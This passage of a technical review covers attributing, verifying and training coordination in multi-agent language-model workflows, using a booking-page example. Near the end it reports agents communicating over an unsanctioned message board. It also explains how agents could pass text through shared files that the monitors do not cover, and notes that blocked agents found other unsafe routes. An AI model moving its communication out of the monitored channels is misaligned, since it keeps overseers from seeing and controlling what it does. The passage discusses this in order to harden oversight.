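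However, unlike the prompted models, the probe was trained on labelled transcripts, so it may have learned regularities of the benchmark, such as which position or role is usually at fault. A classifier trained only on step numbers and agent names would test this, but the study compares the probe only with prompting. On both kinds of log, the best commercial model also found the right step more often than any probe.

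### Tracing an error through a graph

Long transcripts bury the relevant steps among many others, so some methods first turn the trace into a graph. A typical procedure works as follows:

1. Make each message, tool call or result a node.
2. Draw an arrow from one node to another if the later one used the earlier one.
3. Start at the wrong result and follow the arrows backward.
4. At each node, check whether the error was already in the input or first appeared in the output.

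*DCFA* (2026) combines a graph of this kind with a closer look at individual chains of dependence, and calls the graph "causal-inspired". The cautious label is justified because an arrow that a model infers from text is a hypothesis about influence, and nobody has changed the earlier step to see whether the later one changes too. Omissions are especially hard to find this way. In the booking run, the arrows lead from the tester's result to the page, then to the task description and the employee's request. Every sentence in the description is correct, and the graph has no node for the missing one. The method can find the error only by comparing the description with what the request required.

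Other methods learn from labelled traces which patterns indicate a fault. In *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), the arrows only link consecutive steps and the agents that took them. A neural network passes information forward and backward along these arrows, combines each agent's steps into a description of its behaviour, and gives every agent and step a probability of being at fault. On the TracerTraj collection, it identified the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%, compared with 54.3% and 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with an ordinary prompt. *ASCon*'s scores are high for 2026, but TracerTraj is different from Who&When, and a model trained on similar traces can use regularities that a prompted model has never seen.

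Trained models can also be faster. *StepFinder* (Zhu et al., 2026) reports higher step accuracy on Who&When than LLM judges, with 79% less inference time than the fastest judge.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

The methods so far read a finished trace. Replay tests a suspected cause by changing it. Canale and Soulis use this procedure:

1. Restore the environment to its state just before the chosen step.
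2. Replace the recorded action with a different one.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own five times, and record how often it succeeds.
4. Do the same again with the original action, as a placebo.
5. Subtract the placebo's success rate from the success rate after the correction.

The placebo is necessary because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without help. When Canale and Soulis repeated the agent's own action at randomly chosen steps of failed runs, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

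In the booking run, correcting either the planner or the coder raises success from 0.6 to 1, an effect of 0.4. Repeating the tester's original test on the same bookings would pass the page again, so correcting the tester's choice of samples raises success from 0 to 1. The tester therefore ranks highest under replay as the place to make a repair, although all three corrections would work.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) redraws an action from the agent's usual policy instead of replacing it with a correct one. This estimates how much the outcome depended on chance at that step, but it can credit a step with the effect of a later one. If the company redraws the coder's action, the coder uses UTC again, yet 60% of the continuations succeed because the tester also gets a new chance. Redrawing the tester's action alone gives the same 60%. Shah's rule is to name the latest step whose redrawing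 has an effect distinguishable from zero, which here is the tester's. The planner also contributed. In the earlier table, redrawing its action raises success to 100%, and the additional 40 percentage points are the planner's own contribution.

Random continuations also make replay require a lot of computation. Suppose the company redraws each of the 60 steps 20 times and lets every run finish. This takes 36,600 steps, equal to 610 full runs, and an estimated success rate of 0.6 would still have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Testing only the start of each agent's turn takes 2,500 steps, or about 42 runs. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a check that needs less computation. It keeps everything before one decision fixed, edits only the text the model sees at that decision, and compares the resulting samples. The company could add "use local time" to the coder's prompt and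 see which clock the coder picks, without finishing the page.

Some tasks can't be rerun, since a replay might send a second email or find a changed website. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns programming and mathematics tasks, but for web browsing it relies on a language model's prediction of the outcome, which is again a judgement about a transcript.

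Agreement among copies restored from the same snapshot doesn't prove that they replay the original run faithfully. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, and saving and restoring it removed every difference. The final score was the same in all cases, and the test used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it doesn't show that such differences lead to wrong attributions.

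Pakhomov and Nijkamp also distinguish between changing what an agent reads and changing the situation. If the company restores the run at the tester's turn and adds the clock to the description in the tester's prompt, the page still uses UTC. This replay shows how the tester would respond to the clock when given a wrong page. To learn what would have happened if the planner had specified the clock, the company has to restart the run before the coder's turn.

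### Dividing responsibility among several steps

As with failure labels, testing one step at a time can count the same failure more than once, because each of the three corrections in the booking run prevents the wrong page. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the responsibility so that the shares add up to the total effect. To calculate it by Shah's method:

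1. Let the agents redraw all their actions, which gives a failure rate of 0 in the booking run.
2. Fix the recorded actions one at a time, in some order, and note how much each raises the failure rate.
3. Repeat this for every possible order and average the increases for each step.

When the actions are fixed in the order planner, coder, tester, the increases are 0.4, 0 and 0.6, the same as the drops calculated above. In the order tester, coder, planner, the entire increase comes from fixing the coder's action. Averaged over all six orders, the shares are 0.3 for the planner, 0.3 for the coder and 0.4 for the tester.

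The coder's share rises from 0 to 0.3 because some orders set the coder to use UTC while the planner writes "local time". That combination would never occur in this workflow, because the coder always follows any clock specified in writing. Shapley values therefore depend partly on runs that would never happen.

They also depend on what replaces an action. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) substitutes safe actions chosen by experts and keeps all other actions as recorded. In the booking run, this method gives the planner no share, because the coder would keep using UTC even after the planner had written the clock. The coder and the tester each receive half.

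| Method | Planner | Coder | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error (Zhang and colleagues) | responsible | | |
| Inevitable failure (Chen and colleagues) | | | responsible |
| Drop in expected success | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Correction minus placebo (Canale and Soulis) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value with redrawn actions (Shah) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value with safe actions (Tang and colleagues) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

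Exact Shapley values soon require too much computation. Tang and colleagues studied simulated economies, markets and social networks, where even a case with four agents and five time steps has 20 actions and more than a million subsets to evaluate. With 1,000 random samples, their estimates usually came very close to the exact values. Shah tested the method on an artificial model in which a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45, and their sum was close to the correct total of 0.91. This confirms the arithmetic, but Shah does not report validating the method on real agent failures, where nobody knows the right shares in advance.

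### From attribution to repair

Most of the accuracy figures above measure agreement with labels, but Canale and Soulis measured whether a diagnosis makes the failed run succeed. The 62 failures they studied come from single agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop, where the agents issue refunds, handle recalls and correct stock records. A diagnosing model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action, but it can't send the agent advice.

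The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised success by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. The weakest raised it by 32.3 points. No two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and every model failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 runs. So attribution can lead to repairs that work, at least for a single agent in a simulated environment that can be restored exactly.

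A model's agreement with the others about the faulty step only roughly predicted its success at repairs. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of cases, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth in repairs. In one run, nine models replaced an incomplete email at step 43, and each succeeded in four or five of five continuations. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which worked in three of five. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded, although the agent's original action at that step had led to success in three of five. A benchmark with step 43 as the only correct label would have scored the useful lookup and the harmful refund change as equally wrong.

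Hindsight also helped GPT-6.1 Sol. In a second test, a model monitored each run as it happened and could replace one action before the outcome was known. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain on the same 62 failures fell from 45.2 to 30.6 points. For the three other models tested both ways, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The evidence for multi-agent workflows is weaker. Who&When, TraceElephant and the tests of ASCon all measure agreement with labels. DoVer, a debugging method for multi-agent systems, tests the diagnosis by editing a plan or message at a suspected step and resuming the run. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that neither DoVer nor the other replay methods they reviewed report how closely the restored state matches the original. *Dittany* (2026), a repair framework for multi-agent applications, starts from the unmet requirement instead of the agent at fault. It compares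 the required results with those already available and looks for work that can still supply what is missing. In the booking run, this could mean asking the planner for the clock without first deciding whether the planner or the tester was at fault.

Rescuing a recorded run also doesn't necessarily prevent the next failure. If the planner never writes the clock, the company can test a permanent repair by counting wrong pages. If the repair didn't work, the chance of seeing no wrong pages in 50 new requests would be only 0.2%. But if the planner omits the clock in one request out of 100, this causes only about 12 wrong pages in 10,000, and the company would need some 2,500 requests without a wrong page to be 95% confident that the repair had worked. For such rare failures, replaying the recorded run with the new prompt or the new sample bookings is a much faster first test.

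## Checking a workflow against formal rules

Replays and test requests cover only the runs that happen, so a test may not reveal that a planner omits the time-zone requirement once in 100 requests. Model checking, a technique for verifying hardware and software, covers every run that a formal model of the system allows, and it can do this without calling a language model.

### From a workflow to a finite set of states

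Since nobody can list every text that a language model might write, the usual solution is to keep only the differences between outputs that affect the rest of the workflow. In the booking workflow, the planner's task description then has three possible forms: its time-zone field contains "UTC", contains "local time", or is missing. The checker follows each possibility, however unlikely.

The remaining control logic is ordinary software with a finite number of states. Here a state consists of who acts next (planner, coder, tester or nobody, once the run is over) and what the field contains. The check works as follows:

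1. Start in the state where the planner acts next and there is no field.
2. List every state that can come next.
3. Repeat this for each new state until no new ones appear.
4. Report any state that breaks a rule, with a path that leads to it.

Ten of the twelve possible states are reachable. The coder and the tester can send a page back and forth any number of times, so there are infinitely many paths, but the search still ends after ten states.

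### A rule about order

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events. In linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, a formula is true or false of a whole run. G *p* means that *p* holds at every step, F *p* that it holds at some step now or later, and *p* U *q* that *q* eventually happens and *p* holds at every step until then. The company's rule that coding may not start before the time-zone field is set becomes

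(¬coding) W field_set

where ¬ means "not" and W is a weaker "until", which also allows runs in which the field is never set and coding never starts.

To check the rule, a program turns it into an automaton, a small machine with three states. It begins in "waiting" and moves permanently to "satisfied" if the field is set first, or to "violated" if coding starts first. The checker runs the automaton alongside the workflow and looks for a path that ends in "violated".

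The booking workflow breaks the rule in two steps. The planner saves a description without the field, and then the coder starts. A path that breaks the rule is called a counterexample. Suppose the company adds a guard to the scaffold that returns control to the planner whenever the field is missing. Seven states are now reachable, and none breaks the rule. This result holds for any language model in the planner's role, because the check does not depend on how the planner behaves.

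The rule is a safety property, which only excludes bad events, so it also holds if the planner omits the field forever and the run never progresses. "Every request eventually gets a page" is a liveness property, and the guarded workflow violates it because the planner may omit the field from its description every time.

The guard catches an omitted value but not a wrong one. Suppose the planner responds to the guard by always entering "UTC" without rereading the request. Every path then satisfies the rule, but the coder follows the field and 12 pages in 100 are still wrong after testing, the same as when the planner never wrote the field. The coder also has less reason to ask, since nothing seems to be missing. To check the value, the workflow needs a second record of the right answer. For example, if the employee picks the clock from a menu on the request form, a rule can require the field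 to match that choice.

The rule is also stricter than necessary. Seventy percent of runs break it, even though every page is correct under the earlier convention that a missing field means UTC.

### Finding broken paths in a workflow graph

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check for four common frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. A separate translator for each framework turns the programmed workflow into a graph whose nodes are model calls, tools, branching points and human approvals, and whose arrows are the permitted transitions. The program then runs six structural checks, such as whether every step can reach an exit and whether each tool step specifies its tools. It also uses automata like the one above to check temporal rules over all paths. It lists the violations it finds, most of them with a path that shows the problem.

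In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority email but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The replies are then never sent, and no error message appears. A test with only urgent email would not reveal the problem, but the graph check finds the dead end immediately.

The company would have to rephrase its rule, because the published grammar doesn't allow "not" before "until". It could give the steps before coding the label "planning" and require every step to be a planning step until the field is set.

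Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate defects. It found structural defects in five and warned that ten had no human approval step. The results show that the program can find such defects, but not how common they are in practice. The approval warnings were less useful than their number suggests, because the reported precision of 0.75, with one false alarm, implies that three of the ten were clearly right and six were arguable.

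Checking all paths can find violations that sampling misses. In one workflow, ten random traces contained no violation of a rule that a person must review drafted email, but the graph check found a path that broke it. The structural checks are also fast, taking about a tenth of a second for a graph of 5,000 nodes, although the 18 test workflows had at most 12 nodes each.

Covering every arrow produces false alarms, because some paths can never occur in practice. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms there are. The program can also mistranslate a workflow. In LangGraph, it recognises an approval step by the word "human" in the step's name, so it mistakes approval steps whose names lack that word for model calls.

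### Agents that wait for each other

When several agents work at the same time, a fault may appear only if their steps happen in a particular order. For example, if a developer agent has locked the code repository and is waiting for the build server, while a test agent has locked the build server and is waiting for the repository, the two agents are deadlocked and neither can continue.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, use a model checker to find and repair such faults. The input is a task description in ordinary language, and the procedure is as follows:

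1. A language model lists the agents, the shared resources and the channels through which the agents may send messages.
2. It writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation similar to program code, which software translates into TLA+, a formal language for concurrent systems. Where an agent will have to decide something, such as whether to approve a draft, the code contains an "either/or".
3. The model checker TLC explores both branches of every such choice and every order in which the agents' steps can happen.
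4. If it finds a deadlock, two agents holding the same lock, or a lock or message left over at the end, the language model receives the counterexample and repairs the code. TLC then checks it again.
5. The output is a coordination protocol that TLC could not fault. Each agent receives its part of the protocol in its prompt, and a monitor blocks any message or lock that is not on the original list.

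In one task, seven agents write a survey paper. The model checker TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The data analyst finishes once it has answered each researcher's first request. The reviewer then asks one researcher for a revision, and that researcher sends the analyst new data and waits for figures, but the analyst has already finished. The reviewer waits for the researcher, and the editor waits for the reviewer. The fix was to have the analyst keep accepting requests until every researcher had reported being done.

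Claude Opus 4.6 wrote protocols for 48 tasks. Thirty passed the check at the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. To test whether passing the check improves runs, Xia and colleagues compared passing and failing versions of the protocol on 15 tasks, with everything else unchanged. Deadlock or livelock, where agents keep acting without making progress, ended 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) with the failing versions and 19 of 135 (14.1%) with the passing versions. This is good evidence that the check improved the agents' behaviour, although the runs repeat only 15 tasks.

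The developer and test agent example comes from one of these tasks. The faulty protocol never deadlocked in nine runs, so ordinary testing could easily have missed the fault.

A larger experiment on all 48 tasks compared ways of implementing the protocol. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs per row.

| How the agents coordinate | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
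|---|---|---|---|
| protocol in prompts, with monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| protocol in prompts, no monitor of channels | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| mediator handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| shared chat, no protocol | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The first two rows use the same protocol, so the difference between them is due to the monitor and not to verification. The mediator was best at preventing deadlocks, but it could not adapt to unexpected tool failures and often left the last objectives unfinished.

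Some runs stalled even with the monitor, because the monitor checks which messages an agent may send but not the order of its steps. TLC had verified the order, but at run time the order is only an instruction in the agent's prompt.

The check also covers only a bounded model, which by default allows at most three waiting messages per channel. When TLC took too long, the repairs sometimes lowered this limit or simplified how agents retry failed work. In a later test of one hard task, TLC did not finish within five minutes at the default limit, so the version that passed was presumably smaller or simpler.

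### Checking that each step has what it needs

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption about model calls, that a step can achieve its intended results if the conditions it requires hold beforehand. The input is a workflow file with written instructions for each step. A language model annotates each step with these required conditions (preconditions) and intended results (postconditions). Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, then tests whether earlier steps establish every precondition. The output is either a pass or the step and condition that failed.

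If the planner's instructions never mention the clock, its postconditions don't include it either, and the coder's precondition "the required clock is known" fails. If the instructions do mention the clock, the workflow passes the check, even if the planner omits the clock one time in five. This method therefore finds gaps in the instructions, and the guard on the time-zone field catches the planner's omissions.

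In one real code-repair workflow, a step had to verify a fix using evidence from the previous step, but it ran without the conversation history and so had no access to that evidence.

To test whether workflows that pass the check perform better, Wang and colleagues randomly picked three passing and three failing workflows for each of two benchmarks and ran them with five language models. On 50 hard software problems, the passing workflows solved 58.3% and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the passing workflows scored 36.6% and the failing ones 27.5%. The headline figure of 11.94% is the average of the two differences, in percentage points.

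This is weaker evidence than the agreement of five models suggests, because all five ran the same few workflows. Even if passing the check were unrelated to quality, the three passing workflows on a benchmark would all beat the three failing ones by chance one time in 20. The passing workflows for software problems also tended to have better retry loops and more precise variables, so the violated conditions may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner test would be to repair only the reported fault in a failing workflow and run it again.

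Some of the conditions are also based on a view about how to do the task well. Of 40 workflows for the paper questions, 21 failed the check, but only 8 still failed after Wang and colleagues removed the conditions that apply to the workflow as a whole. Workflows most often violated those conditions by not judging the answer choices together. The higher scores may therefore partly reflect the benefit of judging the choices together.

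The method can also check a recorded run against the conditions, using a language model to judge those that a program can't check. In a small test on 20 paper questions that the workflow had got wrong, revisions based on the violated condition solved about 7 percentage points more of the questions than revisions made without knowing the condition.

### Rules about what an agent could have known

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, checks rules while the workflow runs. The workflow program attaches a rule to a decision, and whether the rule holds determines which branch the workflow takes. Each rule refers only to events that the deciding agent could have known about, which are its own past events and those connected to it by a chain of messages that have arrived.

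In Bollig's example, one agent tests a code change, another looks for security problems, and a committer decides whether to merge the change. The committer may merge only if it knows of a passing test and of no later failure or restart. The security check must also be clear, and both results must concern the version it is about to merge. If the tester has just found a failure but its message is still on the way, the committer can merge without breaking the rule. A central log would show the failure before the merge, but the committer could not have known about it. The rule therefore tests only whether the information available to the committer justified its decision.

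To evaluate such rules, each agent keeps a vector clock, which counts how many of every other agent's events it has been informed of. Suppose the booking planner produces four events in order: it sets the field to UTC, sends the description, changes the field to local time, and sends a correction. When the description arrives, the coder's count for the planner is 2 and its recorded value for the field is "UTC", so the coder may start. When the correction arrives, the count rises to 4 and "local time" replaces "UTC". If the correction arrives first, the coder keeps "local time" when the description arrives, because that value has the higher count.

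Bollig proved that an agent's calculation always gives the same answer as the rule's definition, and checked the central theorem in Lean. Checking the code-review rule took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test with 32 agents, the added data grew to 17 kilobytes. The evaluation did not measure whether such rules lead to better merges.

### Stale reads and conflicting writes

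The coder that starts before the correction arrives has acted on a stale read, an observation that was correct when the agent made it but is no longer correct when the agent saves its work. A related problem is conflicting writes, where one agent overwrites another's change without having seen it. The table shows a two-agent timeline for each problem.

| Time | Stale read | Conflicting writes |
|---|---|---|
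| 0 | The coder reads "UTC" in the task description. | Two coders read the same version of the date functions. |
| 1 | The planner changes the field to "local time". | The second coder saves a corrected version. |
| 2 | The coder saves a page that uses UTC. | The first coder saves its own version and erases the correction. |

Neither timeline has to produce an error message. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives a formal definition of the first problem. Operation *i* is stale if another agent's operation *j* writes to something that *i* has read, and

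read time of *i* < write time of *j* < write time of *i*

and the value that *i* read differs from the value that *j* wrote. In the table, the times are 0 < 1 < 2 and the values are "UTC" and "local time".

Databases have had problems with concurrent reads and writes for decades, but an agent may spend minutes generating text between reading and writing, which gives other agents more time to change the same data. Conflicting writes also occur in deployed software. Khan used the regression test of deer-flow, an agent application by ByteDance, to reproduce a silent lost update in it.

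Khan's detection method, published in June 2026, takes a log of what each operation read and wrote, and when. It searches the log for operations that meet the definition of a stale read. Khan used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs, to prove that the detector reports a stale read if and only if the log contains one.

This proof rules out missed cases and false alarms relative to the definition, but a stale read may do no harm. Khan found that a flagged difference changed an agent's decision between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the agent's role. A language model's output also varies from run to run, so a coder that had read "local time" might still have used UTC. The detector can show that the coder's information was out of date, but not that this caused the wrong page.

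The company could prevent stale reads by locking the task description until the coder has finished. It could instead check before each save whether anything the coder read has changed and, if so, have the coder redo the work. In Khan's experiments, locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking before each save usually made no measurable difference to token use, although it added about 8% on one workload.

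### When some bad paths remain

A rule over all paths fails if a single path breaks it, but the company can't remove every bad path. For example, the planner can always write the wrong clock, so it is useful to know how often it does. Probabilistic model checking gives each transition a probability and calculates the chance of reaching a bad state.

Suppose there is no guard and the planner omits the field in 10% of requests, whichever clock they need. As before, the coder uses UTC when the field is missing, 30% of requests need local time, and the tester misses 40% of wrong pages. The probability that a wrong page gets past the tester is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.2%, so the workflow would fail a rule that allows at most 1%.

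But the company has to estimate the 10% omission rate from data. If it saw 5 omissions in 50 runs, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 4% to 21%. The probability of a wrong page could then be from 0.5% to 2.6%, even if the other two figures are exact, so the check can't establish whether the workflow meets the limit. A new prompt or language model would also change the omission rate, so the company would have to estimate it again. The guarantee from the guard would still hold because it depends only on the control logic.

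*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing rules for language-model agents and classifies only one as probabilistic. The system in that study, ProbGuard, estimates during a run whether a violation is likely and gives an early warning if it is.

### What a passed check leaves open

A workflow can pass every check and still produce bad work. TLC can show that seven agents writing a survey paper never reach a deadlock within the bounded model, but it can't show that they will ever finish the paper or that its claims are true. Blocking forbidden actions doesn't guarantee good results either. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of tool-using agents in which a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other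 unsafe routes.

The rule itself can also be wrong. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In *Lean4Agent*, by contrast, a manual review found errors in only 36 of 1,460 annotations, and correcting them changed no verdict. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of their review's main claims at the lowest level of certainty. A company that has a language model write its rules should therefore test them on runs where it knows the right verdict. GPT-6 Astra wrote workflows with Bollig's rules in six trials. One draft applied a condition to the wrong agent's history, and tests that the model had also written revealed the mistake.

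People make such mistakes too. As printed, one of the sample rules by Xavier and colleagues places approval after a software deployment instead of before it. By their definition, the automaton reports a violation only when a second deployment happens before any approval, so a run that deploys once and never gets approval would pass.

Finally, a check covers only the channels its model includes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents under test in a July incident had communicated over an unsanctioned message board. Agents can also communicate through ordinary files. The monitor in *TraceFix* blocks undeclared messages sent with its coordination tools but leaves agents free to use their other tools, so two agents that can open the same file could exchange text there. In Bollig's method, such text would carry no vector clock, and the monitor could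 treat something an agent had read in the file as unknown to that agent. Before relying on a check, the booking company would therefore have to list every file and tool that more than one of its agents can reach, and either add each one to the model or remove the shared access.

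## Training agents to coordinate

A guard on the time-zone field stops the coder from starting too early, but the planner remains as likely as before to enter the wrong clock. To change that, the company can train the language models behind its agents. The Dec-POMDP then states the goal, which is to find the model parameters θ with the highest expected team reward:

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

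Nobody has to write down the probabilities in T and O for this, because the company can run the workflow and see what happens. A typical training method repeats three steps:

1. Let the current agents complete many runs.
2. Score each run with the team's reward.
3. For each agent, make its responses more likely if the run scored better than expected, and less likely if it scored worse.

In the third step, the parameters of agent *i* move in the direction

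A × ∇ log πᵢ(*a*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)

where *a*ᵢ is the agent's response, *h*ᵢ is its local history, and the advantage, A, is the difference between the run's score and the expected score. Each agent can have its own update because the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum.

Many methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. Training can use information that no single agent has, such as all the agents' histories or the hidden state of a simulator, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own local history. For example, a scoring program can compare the finished page with the employee's request during training, while the coder reads only the task description.

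### MAGRPO

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced multi-agent group relative policy optimisation (MAGRPO). It extends a common method for training a single model, which compares several answers to the same question. MAGRPO works as follows:

1. Pick a task and give each agent its own prompt.
2. Have every agent write *G* responses. The agents' first responses form the first joint action, their second responses the second, and so on.
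3. Score each joint action with the team's reward. If the task has several turns, add the feedback to the prompts and continue.
4. For each turn of run *g*, add up the rewards from that turn to the end. This sum is the return, R_g.
5. Subtract the group's average return to get the advantage: A_g = R_g − (R₁ + … + R_G)/G.
6. Update every agent with the same advantage.

Here are four runs of the booking workflow on one request that needs local time. As before, a coder that finds no field uses UTC.

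| Run | Planner | Tester | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | writes the field | passes a correct page | 1 | +0.25 |
| 2 | writes the field | passes a correct page | 1 | +0.25 |
| 3 | omits the field | catches the error | 1 | +0.25 |
| 4 | omits the field | misses the error | 0 | −0.75 |

Writing the field has an average advantage of +0.25 and omitting it has −0.25, so the planner learns to write it. But run 3 on its own encourages the planner to omit the field, and run 4 discourages the coder's actions as well as the planner's omission. If the request needs UTC, all four runs earn 1, so every advantage is zero and the agents learn nothing from the group.

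In their writing experiments, Liu and colleagues trained two small models (Qwen3-1.7B) to summarise Reddit posts, with one model writing a short summary and the other a detailed one. The pair reached 94.5% of the maximum reward, against 36.7% for an untrained single model of about the same total size, and wrote three times as fast because both agents worked at once. On a second task, writing introductions to scientific papers from their abstracts, the pair scored 93.1% and the single model 44.9%.

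The reward measured the two texts' lengths, their shared vocabulary and their use of transition words, none of which shows whether a summary is accurate. The single model also had no training on this reward. Liu and colleagues later trained a single model on the same three measures, and its summary score rose from 30.3 to 91.7 or 94.5, depending on the training method. The MAGRPO pair scored 93.5. On this task, the gain came from training on the reward, and a second agent added speed at most.

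The coding experiments are more informative because they include unit tests. One agent wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function, and neither saw the other's work. The reward had levels for defining the required functions, using valid syntax, passing tests and calling the helper, in that order. A program earned nothing for a level until it had met the earlier ones. HumanEval is a standard set of 164 programming problems, and CoopHumanEval contains problems that divide naturally into two functions.

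| System | HumanEval: tests passed | HumanEval: cooperation score | CoopHumanEval: tests passed | CoopHumanEval: cooperation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One larger model, untrained | 64.8% | – | 63.4% | – |
| One larger model, trained | 65.6% | – | 66.7% | – |
| Two agents, untrained | 42.5% | 22.7% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Two agents, MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6% | 83.4% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| Two agents, MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4% | 84.9% | 75.0% | 86.3% |

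Training helped the pair. On HumanEval, however, the one-turn pair recovered only most of the performance lost by dividing the work, and it still passed fewer tests than the untrained single model. The pair with several turns did better, but it also received error reports from a code checker and from running the program, which are new exogenous signals that the single models did not have. The best evidence for learned coordination is the one-turn result on CoopHumanEval, where the pair beat the trained single model by 4.5 points without such reports.

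### What a belief-conditioned critic adds

If the only reward comes at the end of a run, MAGRPO gives every turn in the run the same advantage. A critic can tell the turns apart. It is a model that learns to predict the team's remaining reward, V, and the advantage of a turn is the change in this prediction plus any immediate reward:

Aₜ = rₜ + γV(next turn) − V(this turn)

If the planner in run 4 above normally writes the field, the critic is perfect and γ = 1, the advantages of the planner, the coder and the tester are −0.4, 0 and −0.6. These match the drops in expected success from the section on failure attribution. The critic can separate the three agents because they take turns. If they acted at the same time, all three would share one advantage.

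*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (October 2026) addresses the difficulty of judging a situation from long text histories. Its small network takes a structured summary of what each agent knows as input. It learns to predict the kind of action the partner will take next, as well as the hidden facts mentioned earlier, such as whether the executor in the phone task already has the information it needs. The network's internal summary goes to the agent and, during training, to a critic that receives both agents' summaries. After training, each agent keeps the small network but no longer needs the critic.

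The table shows success rates for four of the tasks and a score for matching the right answer in the two question-answering tasks. All agents started from the same four-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Test cases | One trained agent | Team with an ordinary critic | Team with the belief-conditioned critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 7 | 70.1% | 78.4% | 92.8% |
| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 3 | 30.1% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
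| Questions with English and Chinese sources | 30 | 51.9% | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Questions with tables and text | 15 | 19.7% | 47.6% | 58.5% |
| Operating a phone | 15 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 77.5% |
| Organising files | 13 | 66.9% | 58.9% | 73.0% |

The belief-conditioned team beat the ordinary team on all six tasks. Its lead over the single agent was negligible for the English and Chinese sources, where scores varied by 3 to 5 points between training runs. In the file task, a single agent that could search and edit did better than the ordinary team, which had to pass every file path between agents.

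The researchers trained each system five times, which shows that the gains don't depend on one lucky training run. But the test used only three bridge maps, and repeated training can't make up for that. The cause of the gains is also uncertain. Versions with only one of the two predictions scored between the ordinary method and the full one on every task, so both predictions seem to help. However, no version had the small network without either prediction, so part of the improvement may come from giving the agents a tidier summary.

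### Dividing the credit

Suppose the planner writes the field and the customer sees the right date. A shared reward gives each of the three agents 1. A counterfactual method measures what the planner's message contributed by replacing it with an omission and keeping the other agents as they are. Expected success falls from 1.00 to 0.88, so the message contributes 0.12, which is the average of 0.4 for the 30% of requests that need local time and zero for the rest.

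The same calculation works for the other agents. If the coder ignored the field and always used UTC, success would again be 0.88, so following the field is also worth 0.12. Removing the tester would change nothing, because it has no errors left to catch. These credits add up to 0.24, although the whole team succeeds 0.30 more often than a coder that always uses UTC and has no tester. Shapley values, which again average over every order in which the agents could join, add up to the full 0.30.

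| Method | Planner | Coder | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Shapley credit | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The tester gets the largest Shapley share because it is useful whenever the planner or the coder has not joined yet. This can change what the team learns. If running the tester subtracted 0.05 from the reward, training on its counterfactual credit of −0.05 would discourage its use, while training on its Shapley credit of 0.07 would keep it. Discouraging its use is right for this team, but the company might want to keep the tester in case someone later changes the planner's prompt.

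*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, the May 2026 survey, compares published versions of these ideas. Dr. MAS adjusts each agent's advantage using the average and spread of that agent's own rewards. For example, a team might succeed in 90% of its runs but call a specialist only for hard requests, half of which succeed. The specialist's ordinary work would look bad compared with the team's average. Using the specialist's own average corrects this and makes training less noisy. But if all three booking agents act once in every run, they have the same average and spread, so the adjustment can't distinguish the planner from the tester.

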